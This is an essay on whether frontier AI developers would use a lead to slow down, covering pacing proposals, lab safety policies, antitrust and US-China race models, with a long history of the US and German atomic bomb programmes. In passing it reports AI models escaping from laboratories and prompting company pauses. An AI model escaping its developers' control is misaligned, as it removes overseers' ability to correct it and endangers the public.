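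| Pacing | A block on models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security |

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train. In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, because a company can get past a threshold by making its model safer, while a cap slows it down whatever it does. But a threshold would be harder to check than a chip count, because the regulator would have to decide how much safety is enough, and nobody has a reliable test for alignment.

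Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two further conditions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Both conditions disadvantage Anthropic in some way, which makes it harder to read the proposal as the company's attempt to write itself an easy law.

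### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles without waiting for a law. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, besides the 14-day wait and the six-week delay in training its next model, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following. During the 14 days, Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work.

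These steps are small next to a lead of several months, and Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the waiting period could grow. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn followed escapes by its models, so they show a company stopping after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's training delay is better evidence for the fourth premise, because the company chose it in advance. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic made that choice less than two weeks after OpenAI had roughly drawn level, when Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI to spend.

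Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the delay was announced. That suggests investors expected the delay to cost little, as Lifland's estimate of a few days also implies. Nobody has yet seen how they would react to a six-month delay.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as they prove their safeguards. Parekh notes that the essay specifies no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. OpenAI has therefore endorsed a limit without saying what would make the company comply if Anthropic or Google did not.

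The companies have written exceptions for this problem into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wasn't adding meaningfully to the overall danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in October 2024, on the reasoning that a second careless developer adds little to the risk from the first. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it would delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

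The February condition is nearly the fourth premise restated as a promise, but a company can always escape it by deciding that it isn't clearly ahead. The older clauses let a company lower its safeguards to match a careless rival, so if every company had them, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Still, a conditional promise can give rivals a reason to be careful in return, which an unconditional promise does not. This works only if rivals can see whether the company is keeping its promise.

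Amodei thinks companies also copy one another's good practices to attract staff, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that under this strategy Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

### Antitrust law and the White House accord

Competitors that want to slow down together may not be legally allowed to agree to it. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models for two months could look like a cartel restricting supply.

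A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. An agreement to share test methods or report incidents is much easier to defend than one to delay products, so the agreements that would gain the most time are the riskiest for the companies to make by themselves.

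A law requiring every frontier company to wait equally long would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. A company can also slow down alone and hope that the others follow, as Anthropic is doing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a private agreement and a law. The heads of the AI companies signed it, and Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Parekh counts it among the measures the industry is taking on its own. Government backing may make companies more willing to act together, but it doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law. Signing the accord also doesn't stop a company from racing when it feels threatened.

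*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three influences on a company's decision to race: impatience for the benefits, damage that would fall largely on others, and the contest with rivals. An agreement that every company kept would remove most of the contest, but the companies would still be impatient and others would still bear much of the damage. So the companies might still agree on a faster pace than the public would choose.

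### Objections to pacing

Leavy complains that Amodei's plan is a gift to China. This is a weak objection to what Anthropic has done so far, because if Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI gains first and the American lead hardly changes. It is a more serious objection to coordinated pacing, which could use up the national lead. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress, which would tighten controls on chips. If they fail and the lead is only three months, a long slowdown would be hard to defend by his own reasoning.

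*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. The assumption draws on a respectable theory that a much stronger state deters attack. But deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, so it offers no protection against a model that escapes from an American laboratory, and a lead in capability makes such a model more dangerous.

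The Chinese newspaper Global Times has objected that pacing protects market dominance. The race models lend this some support, since several of them show better outcomes with fewer competitors. Under Amodei's plan, a waiting period would hold back the companies at the front while smaller ones carried on, which should help the smaller ones catch up. But any company that caught up would have to pay for audits, evaluators and secure data centres, which established companies can afford more easily. The objection is stronger for Chinese companies, because Amodei would combine pacing with tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

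Karpf objected to the September essay on different grounds. He doesn't want the company that is winning the race to set its pace. At the time, Anthropic was reportedly telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. Two months later it raised $81 billion from the public, and it now answers to shareholders.

The November proposal partly answers this objection because it would give an agency the power to stop a training run, but Amodei does not control whether any agency gets that power. Parekh recalls that Washington called Amodei's September plan a hoax, even though Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had welcomed it within hours. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature. Until one becomes law, the companies will keep setting their own pace, as Karpf feared.

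### Whether China might reciprocate

Spending the lead is easier if China slows down too. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other was doing so. Carlsmith's example had the same structure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when that is true. It gives a country a value of 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* for losing safely and 0 for a disaster, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. The table below applies this to two countries that start level. Racing against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73% (an invented figure), but a winner that raced has only an 85% chance of a safe result.

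| What the two countries do | Value to the first if *W* = 0.3 | Value to the first if *W* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Only the first races | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Both race | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Only the second races | 0.70 | 0.39 |

If the winner's advantage is small, a country does best by doing whatever its rival does, so two countries that trust each other can both go slowly. If the advantage is large, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive, which would make the advantage large.

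Katzke and Futerman reply that the same belief makes racing far more dangerous, because it also raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of the systems. If a country that raced had only a 50% chance of a safe result, racing alone would be worth 0.42 in the right-hand column, less than the 0.60 from both going slowly. Whether China would reciprocate therefore depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is. American leaders can't decide that for them, though shared evidence of incidents might help.

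A leader can also offer something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. Aschenbrenner would offer China a similar deal from a position of strength. Amodei's plan offers less, since it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. He argues that the chips secure the lead that makes pacing possible, but the restrictions also give China reason to suspect that pacing is meant to keep it behind.

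In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use a hotline to tell each other about an accident, but not to verify whether the other has slowed down. Checking that would require inspections of some kind, and companies in both countries would have to let the inspectors in.

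## The American and German bomb programmes, 1939 to 1945

During the Second World War, the United States spent about $2 billion on an atomic bomb, while Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research and never started a full-scale bomb programme. Without inspectors in German laboratories, the Americans could not be sure of this until the last months of the war in Europe.

### What a bomb required

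An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Two materials were suitable. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a factory has to enrich the uranium, using the tiny difference in mass to separate the two. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can extract it much more easily. But the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, such as graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen). The bomb must also bring its material together fast enough. A uranium bomb can do this by firing one piece at another down a gun barrel, while a plutonium bomb needs precisely timed explosives that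 squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts a major political commitment as a further requirement, because the industrial work was so large.

### Level until the middle of 1942

Germany started earlier. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) recounts that physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg alerted two parts of the government in April 1939, which led to two rival programmes. The scientists involved became known as the Uranium Club. When war broke out in September 1939, the Army took over and brought in Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, to work out the theory of chain reactions.

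In the United States, the refugee physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller had the idea of writing to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed the letter because Roosevelt would recognise his name. Roosevelt set up a committee, which received $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. The decisive idea came from Britain, where two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, realised in early 1940 that fast neutrons could set off a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. They estimated that a pound or two would be enough, whereas an earlier published estimate had been in tons. Their figure was much too low, but it made a bomb look practical. Their memorandum led to the British MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. According to Ord, the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew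 over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

| Date | United States and Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| April 1939 | | The first Uranium Club meets |
| August to October 1939 | Einstein signs the letter, which reaches Roosevelt on October 11 | The Army takes over uranium research |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | |
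| January 1941 | | Walther Bothe finds that German graphite absorbs too many neutrons |
| July 1941 | The MAUD committee reports | |
| December 1941 | Washington puts Arthur Compton in charge of reactors | The Army decides to give up the project |
| June 1942 | The US Army begins to take over | The armaments minister approves little beyond reactor research |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago | |
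| September 1944 | The first large plutonium reactor starts at Hanford | |
| Spring 1945 | | The last reactor experiment, at Haigerloch, fails to sustain itself |
| July 1945 | The Trinity test explodes the first atomic bomb | |

Judging by their reactor experiments, the two programmes were about level in mid-1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares when each side first saw the number of neutrons grow in a pile of uranium and moderator. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel achieved this in Leipzig in about May, and Fermi's group in Chicago in June or July, which put Germany a month or two ahead on this measure.

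Both piles still depended on an outside source of neutrons, and a reactor that could run without one would need far more material. The Leipzig pile contained about 570 kg of uranium and 140 kg of heavy water, while Fermi's already contained about 32,000 kg of graphite. By December 1942, Fermi had more than 350,000 kg of graphite and over 40,000 kg of uranium metal and oxide. On December 2, his reactor sustained a chain reaction for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

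### The German decision of 1942

Germany's leaders gave up on a wartime bomb in stages, over about six months. By late 1941, the German advance had stalled outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. On December 5, Erich Schumann, the head of the Army's research department, told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to have an application "in the foreseeable future". The Army wanted results within nine months (Popp and de Klerk, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, 2023). A bomb could not meet that deadline, and the Army handed the project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

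In June 1942, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved a bunker for a large reactor in Berlin and some other building work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* attributes the decision to Hitler, but the more detailed accounts by Reed and by Popp and de Klerk attribute it to the Army and Speer.

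The two governments had received similar forecasts. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Speer and the physicists expected a German bomb to take three to four years. In November 1941, an American scientific committee had estimated that bombs might be available in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. Roosevelt accepted its recommendations, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima three years and nine months after the report. The forecast persuaded Washington to start at a time when the United States was only just entering the war and its factories were out of reach of enemy bombers. The same timescale gave Berlin a reason not to start, because Germany needed weapons at once for a war that was going badly.

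Germany's best opportunity had come two years earlier. By the summer of 1940, physicists on both sides could infer from published work that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. Popp and colleagues think a determined German programme begun then might just have produced a few bombs by 1944, though they consider it very unlikely. But Germany had just defeated France in six weeks and did not seem to need a new weapon. The Army's report of February 1942 praised the element's promise, but the technical part shows that nobody had worked on it.

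### The two efforts in numbers

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About $2 billion | About 10 million marks |
| Staff | About 125,000 at the peak in 1944 | Fewer than 100 |
| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge | 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |
| Heavy water | 6,300 kg in one research reactor | 1,400 kg in the last reactor experiment |
| First self-sustaining reactor | December 1942 | None |
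| Most powerful reactors | 250 megawatts each, at Hanford | None |

Estimates of the German effort vary. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives a budget of 8 million marks and "fewer than a thousand scientists", a looser figure than the one in the table. Popp and de Klerk convert 10 million marks to $2 million and conclude that the American effort was 1,000 times as large. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, 10 million marks would be $4 million and the ratio would be 500. Germany also had a smaller economy, and Popp and colleagues estimate that spending 2 billion marks would have strained it about as much as $2 billion strained America's. By that estimate, the American effort was about 200 times as large relative to what each country could afford.

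Germany spent 2 billion marks on another new weapon, the V-2 rocket. About 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on it, and a third of them died. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost about $390 million, which Popp and colleagues estimate was roughly half the cost of the V-2. A lack of money therefore can't fully explain why Germany did not try to make plutonium.

Germany's limited industrial capacity is a better explanation in the case of the uranium bomb, which took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers. Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium, used close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and a German plant of that size would have been within reach of Allied bombers. Heisenberg was right that Germany could not enrich enough uranium during the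 war.

### Organisation, emigration and the graphite question

*Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of a recent book on the subject, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure. Coordination was certainly poor, as the Uranium Club's members worked in 22 institutes in 12 cities, and groups working on the same problem never met to compare progress. Heisenberg and the Army physicist Kurt Diebner ran separate reactor experiments until near the end of the war. In 1941, the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff at the main institute in Berlin. Döpel, his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician carried out the Leipzig experiments, which briefly put Germany in front.

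The American programme was not well organised at first either. By Ord's count, it spent only $15 million in the three years before September 1942, and more than 100 times as much in the next three. General Leslie Groves, who had been supervising construction of the Pentagon, took charge that September. Within days he was securing uranium ore, buying land and approaching contractors. No German official had comparable resources or authority.

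Emigration helped the Allies as much as it hurt Germany. Hitler's persecution of Jewish scientists drove many of the best physicists abroad, including several who did most to get the Allied programmes started. Frisch and Peierls had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the Uranium Club's members. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a German equivalent to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle, because German officials had no sound account of how a bomb would work on which to base a decision. Heisenberg spent half a page on the subject in a 42-page report on reactors, and he described something closer to an exploding reactor than a bomb. American scientists had also been thinking about slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle, but the British corrected them, and the Germans had nobody to do the same.

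The best-known technical explanation concerns graphite. In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons the purest available German graphite absorbed, and concluded that carbon was useless as a moderator. Germany instead relied on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked. Many accounts, including those by Ord and by Reed in 2020, treat Bothe's result as a mistake that delayed the German programme.

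*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. A material's tendency to absorb neutrons, expressed as an area, is 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon. It was 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for Bothe's sample. The impurities in Bothe's sample therefore absorbed five times as much as those in the best American graphite (4.5 against 0.9). The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million spoil the graphite.

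Bothe's actual mistake came when he burned some of the graphite, measured the ash, and attributed the remaining absorption to carbon itself. Boron had escaped during the burning, by a process that chemists did not understand until the 1950s. Another German physicist found the boron a few months later. Knowing about it would not have solved the problem, because the purity of American graphite came mainly from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that rejecting German graphite was reasonable, and Reed, a co-author of the 2026 paper, now agrees. One bad measurement is therefore no longer a sound explanation for why Germany lost the race.

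The layout of the German reactors was a more genuine technical weakness. Most German experiments stacked uranium and moderator in layers, whereas Szilard had worked out by July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced evenly through the moderator would work better. This slowed the Germans down, though a better layout would not have given them the uranium and heavy water they lacked.

### What the German scientists intended

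Historians agree that Germany had no large bomb programme, but disagree about whether its scientists wanted one. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, calls Heisenberg's part in the project the most controversial aspect of his life.

Mark Walker, a leading historian of the German programme, argues in the PBS article *Nazis and the Bomb* that Germany did not build a bomb because its leaders "did not really try". He adds that Heisenberg and his colleagues did not slow their research to deny Hitler a weapon, but that only Diebner's group pushed as hard as it could.

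Popp and de Klerk argue that the German scientists deliberately held back, even from completing a reactor, so that politicians would not become interested in a bomb. The scientists' reports never asked for more money or staff. Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, although it could have made the first traces of plutonium for study. This is suggestive, but scientists who thought a bomb was many years away might have behaved in a similar way. They would also have had good reason not to promise Hitler's government a weapon they couldn't deliver. In their later paper with Reed, Popp and de Klerk are more cautious, and say of the scientists' motives that "we will never know".

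The best evidence of what the German scientists thought comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten of them for six months in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, most did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" had been bluffing. Later, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of his closest collaborators, said the physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed.

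The scientists' disbelief counts against the idea that they had knowingly kept a feasible wartime bomb from Hitler, since they would then have had less reason to be astonished that the Americans had built one. Weizsäcker gave his explanation after Germany had lost, when the scientists had their reputations to think of. But the recordings can't settle the matter. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the German originals of the transcripts appear to be lost, that the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and that some of them, such as Diebner, hardly spoke.

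### How large the American lead was

The clearest milestone for measuring the American lead is a reactor that sustains its own chain reaction. Fermi's reactor first did this on December 2, 1942. No German reactor had done so by April 23, 1945, when American troops captured Haigerloch, the village in southern Germany where Heisenberg's group had built its last experiment. The lead was therefore at least 28 months, and nobody knows how much longer the Germans would have needed.

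In AI terms, this was a capability lead, and it had grown from nothing in under three years. In mid-1942, someone comparing the latest results from Leipzig and Chicago would have called the race even, since those results could not show that the United States, but not Germany, was about to build an industry.

The American lead in bombs was longer still. The United States took about 31 months to go from Fermi's reactor to the Trinity test. If the Haigerloch reactor had worked on the day the Americans arrived, and Germany had then matched the American pace, its first bomb would have come in late 1947. Germany did not have the materials to match that pace. A natural-uranium reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kg. Hanford's three reactors could produce that much in 11 days. The American research reactor with 6,300 kg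 of heavy water, over four times as much as at Haigerloch, ran at 0.3 megawatts and would have needed about 77 years to make the same amount.

### What the Allies believed

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Fission research*, Germany then had the only military research effort in the field, and its conquests brought it the world's richest supplies of uranium and heavy water. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that many people believed Germany might be up to two years ahead.

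American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. On June 22, a few weeks after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg, Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, observes that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and that their government would draw the same conclusions. He also wanted more support for the American programme, and the warning was a good argument for it.

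Scientific libraries held better evidence. In Britain, Peierls went through the German physics journals from the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of the authors were people any serious bomb programme would have needed. British intelligence could also follow Heisenberg's movements and had a spy in a German scientific publishing house. By the end of 1943, it had concluded that the Germans were making no real progress towards a bomb.

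In January 1944 Groves wrote that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not treat it as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material. According to The New York Review of Books, one worrying sign was that the Germans were accumulating heavy water, for which nobody could think of any use except a chain reaction. In March, Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, read a newly published German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception. Officials were nevertheless becoming less worried. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was saying that it had been in one early on.

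In 1943 Groves set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and look for the German programme. Its scientific leader was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally. According to HistoryNet, a few clues from France and the Netherlands led him to the university in Strasbourg, where the Germans had appointed several leading scientists. Allied troops took the city in late November 1944, and in Weizsäcker's office the team found letters and files that named the German project's main institutes and its head.

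Goudsmit used these papers, laboratory inspections, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity to conclude that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He reached this conclusion 29 months after Speer's meeting. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project around this time, but the work continued. Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation. Wellerstein writes that Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

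After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists again described a close race with Germany, according to *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). This helped convince the public, although Groves and his staff knew by then that the race had not been close.

The Germans misjudged the gap in the other direction. Wellerstein finds that they believed they were well ahead and expected the Allies to want their reactor research after the war. In February 1945, the FBI reported that German intelligence had asked one of its agents in America, whom the FBI secretly controlled, where the Americans were making heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from neutrons. By then, Hanford's reactors, which used graphite instead of heavy water, were already producing plutonium for the bomb.

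## What the bomb race shows about leads

People cite the Manhattan Project to support several largely unrelated claims about AI. Aschenbrenner uses it to argue that a democracy must develop powerful AI first. Amodei makes much the same argument without mentioning the bomb. Willison reports that in the summer of 2026, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US".

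Others take the Manhattan Project as proof that a state-run crash programme works. Burnham and Fixler (2025) write in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has explicitly compared AI to the project, and that allies of the administration want AI initiatives modelled on it. Such calls were common before ChatGPT. Martin and Halina mention one in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from Ron Brachman, formerly of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build a system as competent as a three-year-old.

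The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the race with Germany was an illusion and that warnings about new races deserve suspicion. Zhao cites another episode in his warning about catastrophic risks. By his account, the physicists thought a test might ignite the atmosphere and ran it anyway. His colleague Leo Gao compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", Axios reports.

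The claim about crash programmes has some support. In under three years, the United States went from level with Germany to at least 28 months ahead. But Germany had no crash programme, so the race shows only that a country making a huge effort can outrun one making a tiny effort. Burnham and Fixler add that the American project drew on decades of open science and on talent from abroad. Martin and Halina point out that physicists had done most of the hard science by 1942, so the money went towards a well-defined engineering problem.

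The bomb race gives less support to the claim that a democracy must get there first. The United States built the bomb first, but that isn't what kept Hitler from getting one, because his government had given up on a wartime bomb by the middle of 1942. Being first would have mattered if Germany had kept going, which nobody in Washington could rule out at the time.

### A lead that nobody could use

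The argument for using a lead for safety work assumes that the leader knows it is ahead. The United States was ahead of Germany from December 1942 at the latest, but didn't know it for nearly two years. A leader can use only the lead it believes it has. In June 1942, Compton thought German bombs might come a year before American ones, so he had no lead he could count on.

The Manhattan Project could have stopped for a year after Fermi's reactor ran and still been ahead when it resumed, since Germany had no working reactor even in April 1945. Its leaders couldn't take advantage of this lead because they didn't know at the time how far behind Germany was.

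So the bomb race gives no direct evidence about what a lead of a few months is worth, because no side ever had to decide what to do with a lead that it knew was a few months long.

Ignorance about Germany also led the Americans to consider a second weapon. Ord recounts that after Fermi's success they began to worry that Germany might have had a reactor for years and could use its radioactive products to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943, some of the leading scientists were frightened enough to start theoretical work on such a poison themselves. They worked out which materials would be easiest to make and which the human body would absorb best. They dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

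Better information could also have sped up the race. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped work if they had learned that Germany dropped its bomb programme in 1942. But good intelligence before then would probably have sped the Americans up, because the Germans were doing well. And if Germany had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing, it would very likely have expanded its programme. News about a rival tends to speed up a race if the rival is close and slow it down if the rival is distant. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety work has to know the size of the gap, but publicising it may alarm the follower.

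A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so provoke others into chasing abilities that nobody has. This danger mainly concerns unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. The article also dismissed some of the talk in Washington of an "AI gap" with China, arguing that America and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. Since then, Chinese models have come within months of the best American ones. A government that now treats China as a serious competitor isn't repeating the mistake about Germany, though it could still misjudge China's speed or intentions.

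### Rotblat leaves and the work goes on

In late November 1944, Goudsmit found that Germany had no bomb. The Trinity test took place about seven and a half months later. During those months the Americans had good evidence that they were far ahead, so the period is relevant to the fourth premise, that a leader would use its lead to slow down.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did act on the news. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he says the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939. He tried to put it out of his mind but kept worrying that German scientists might not have the same scruples.

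In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat describes how he lost his reasons for working on the bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. He stayed because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he heard late that year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

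The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had made up the conversations in it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

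Rotblat later tried to explain why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed that using the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work was used.

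This is one man's impression, drawn from conversations he had before he gave notice and long afterwards. But the CERN Courier reports a similar account from Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos. Near the end of his life he told the BBC, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. According to Physics Today, the project kept up its pace after Hitler's defeat largely out of inertia.

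Officials found new reasons for the bomb as well. The most respectable was to end the war with Japan without an invasion, which by many estimates would kill far more people than a bombing. Ord lists others, including ending the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share of the victory and impressing Moscow before the settlement in Europe. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, gave the cruder reason that Congress would want to know what the country had got for the two billion dollars it had spent.

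The bomb project is a poor test of whether an AI developer would slow down, because the United States was still at war with Japan. People were dying in the Pacific every week, so delay risked more deaths, and the project's leaders had no planned safety work that needed more time. The case is better evidence about motives. Fear of Germany had persuaded many of the scientists to join, but by 1945 the project could continue without that fear.

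Some scientists did get time to think, but they had no say in the decision to use the bomb. The Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems, so the pace there was gentler, and according to the CERN Courier people began to discuss the future of nuclear energy after the war. In the Franck Report, a group of them urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and, as Martin and Halina note, foresaw much of the Cold War, including the arms race. On July 17, 1945, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had the chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached the president.

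### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The race did include one famous piece of safety work. In July 1942, a small group of theorists, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, met in Berkeley (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight), where they considered what became the hydrogen bomb. In that design, a fission bomb heats deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release more energy. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy, and if that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

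In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled what happened next. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe stayed behind to check whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he got back. Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos, at Teller's request.

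The best-known version of the argument is a secret report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, wrote in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the reasoning. Konopinski's team compared two rates:

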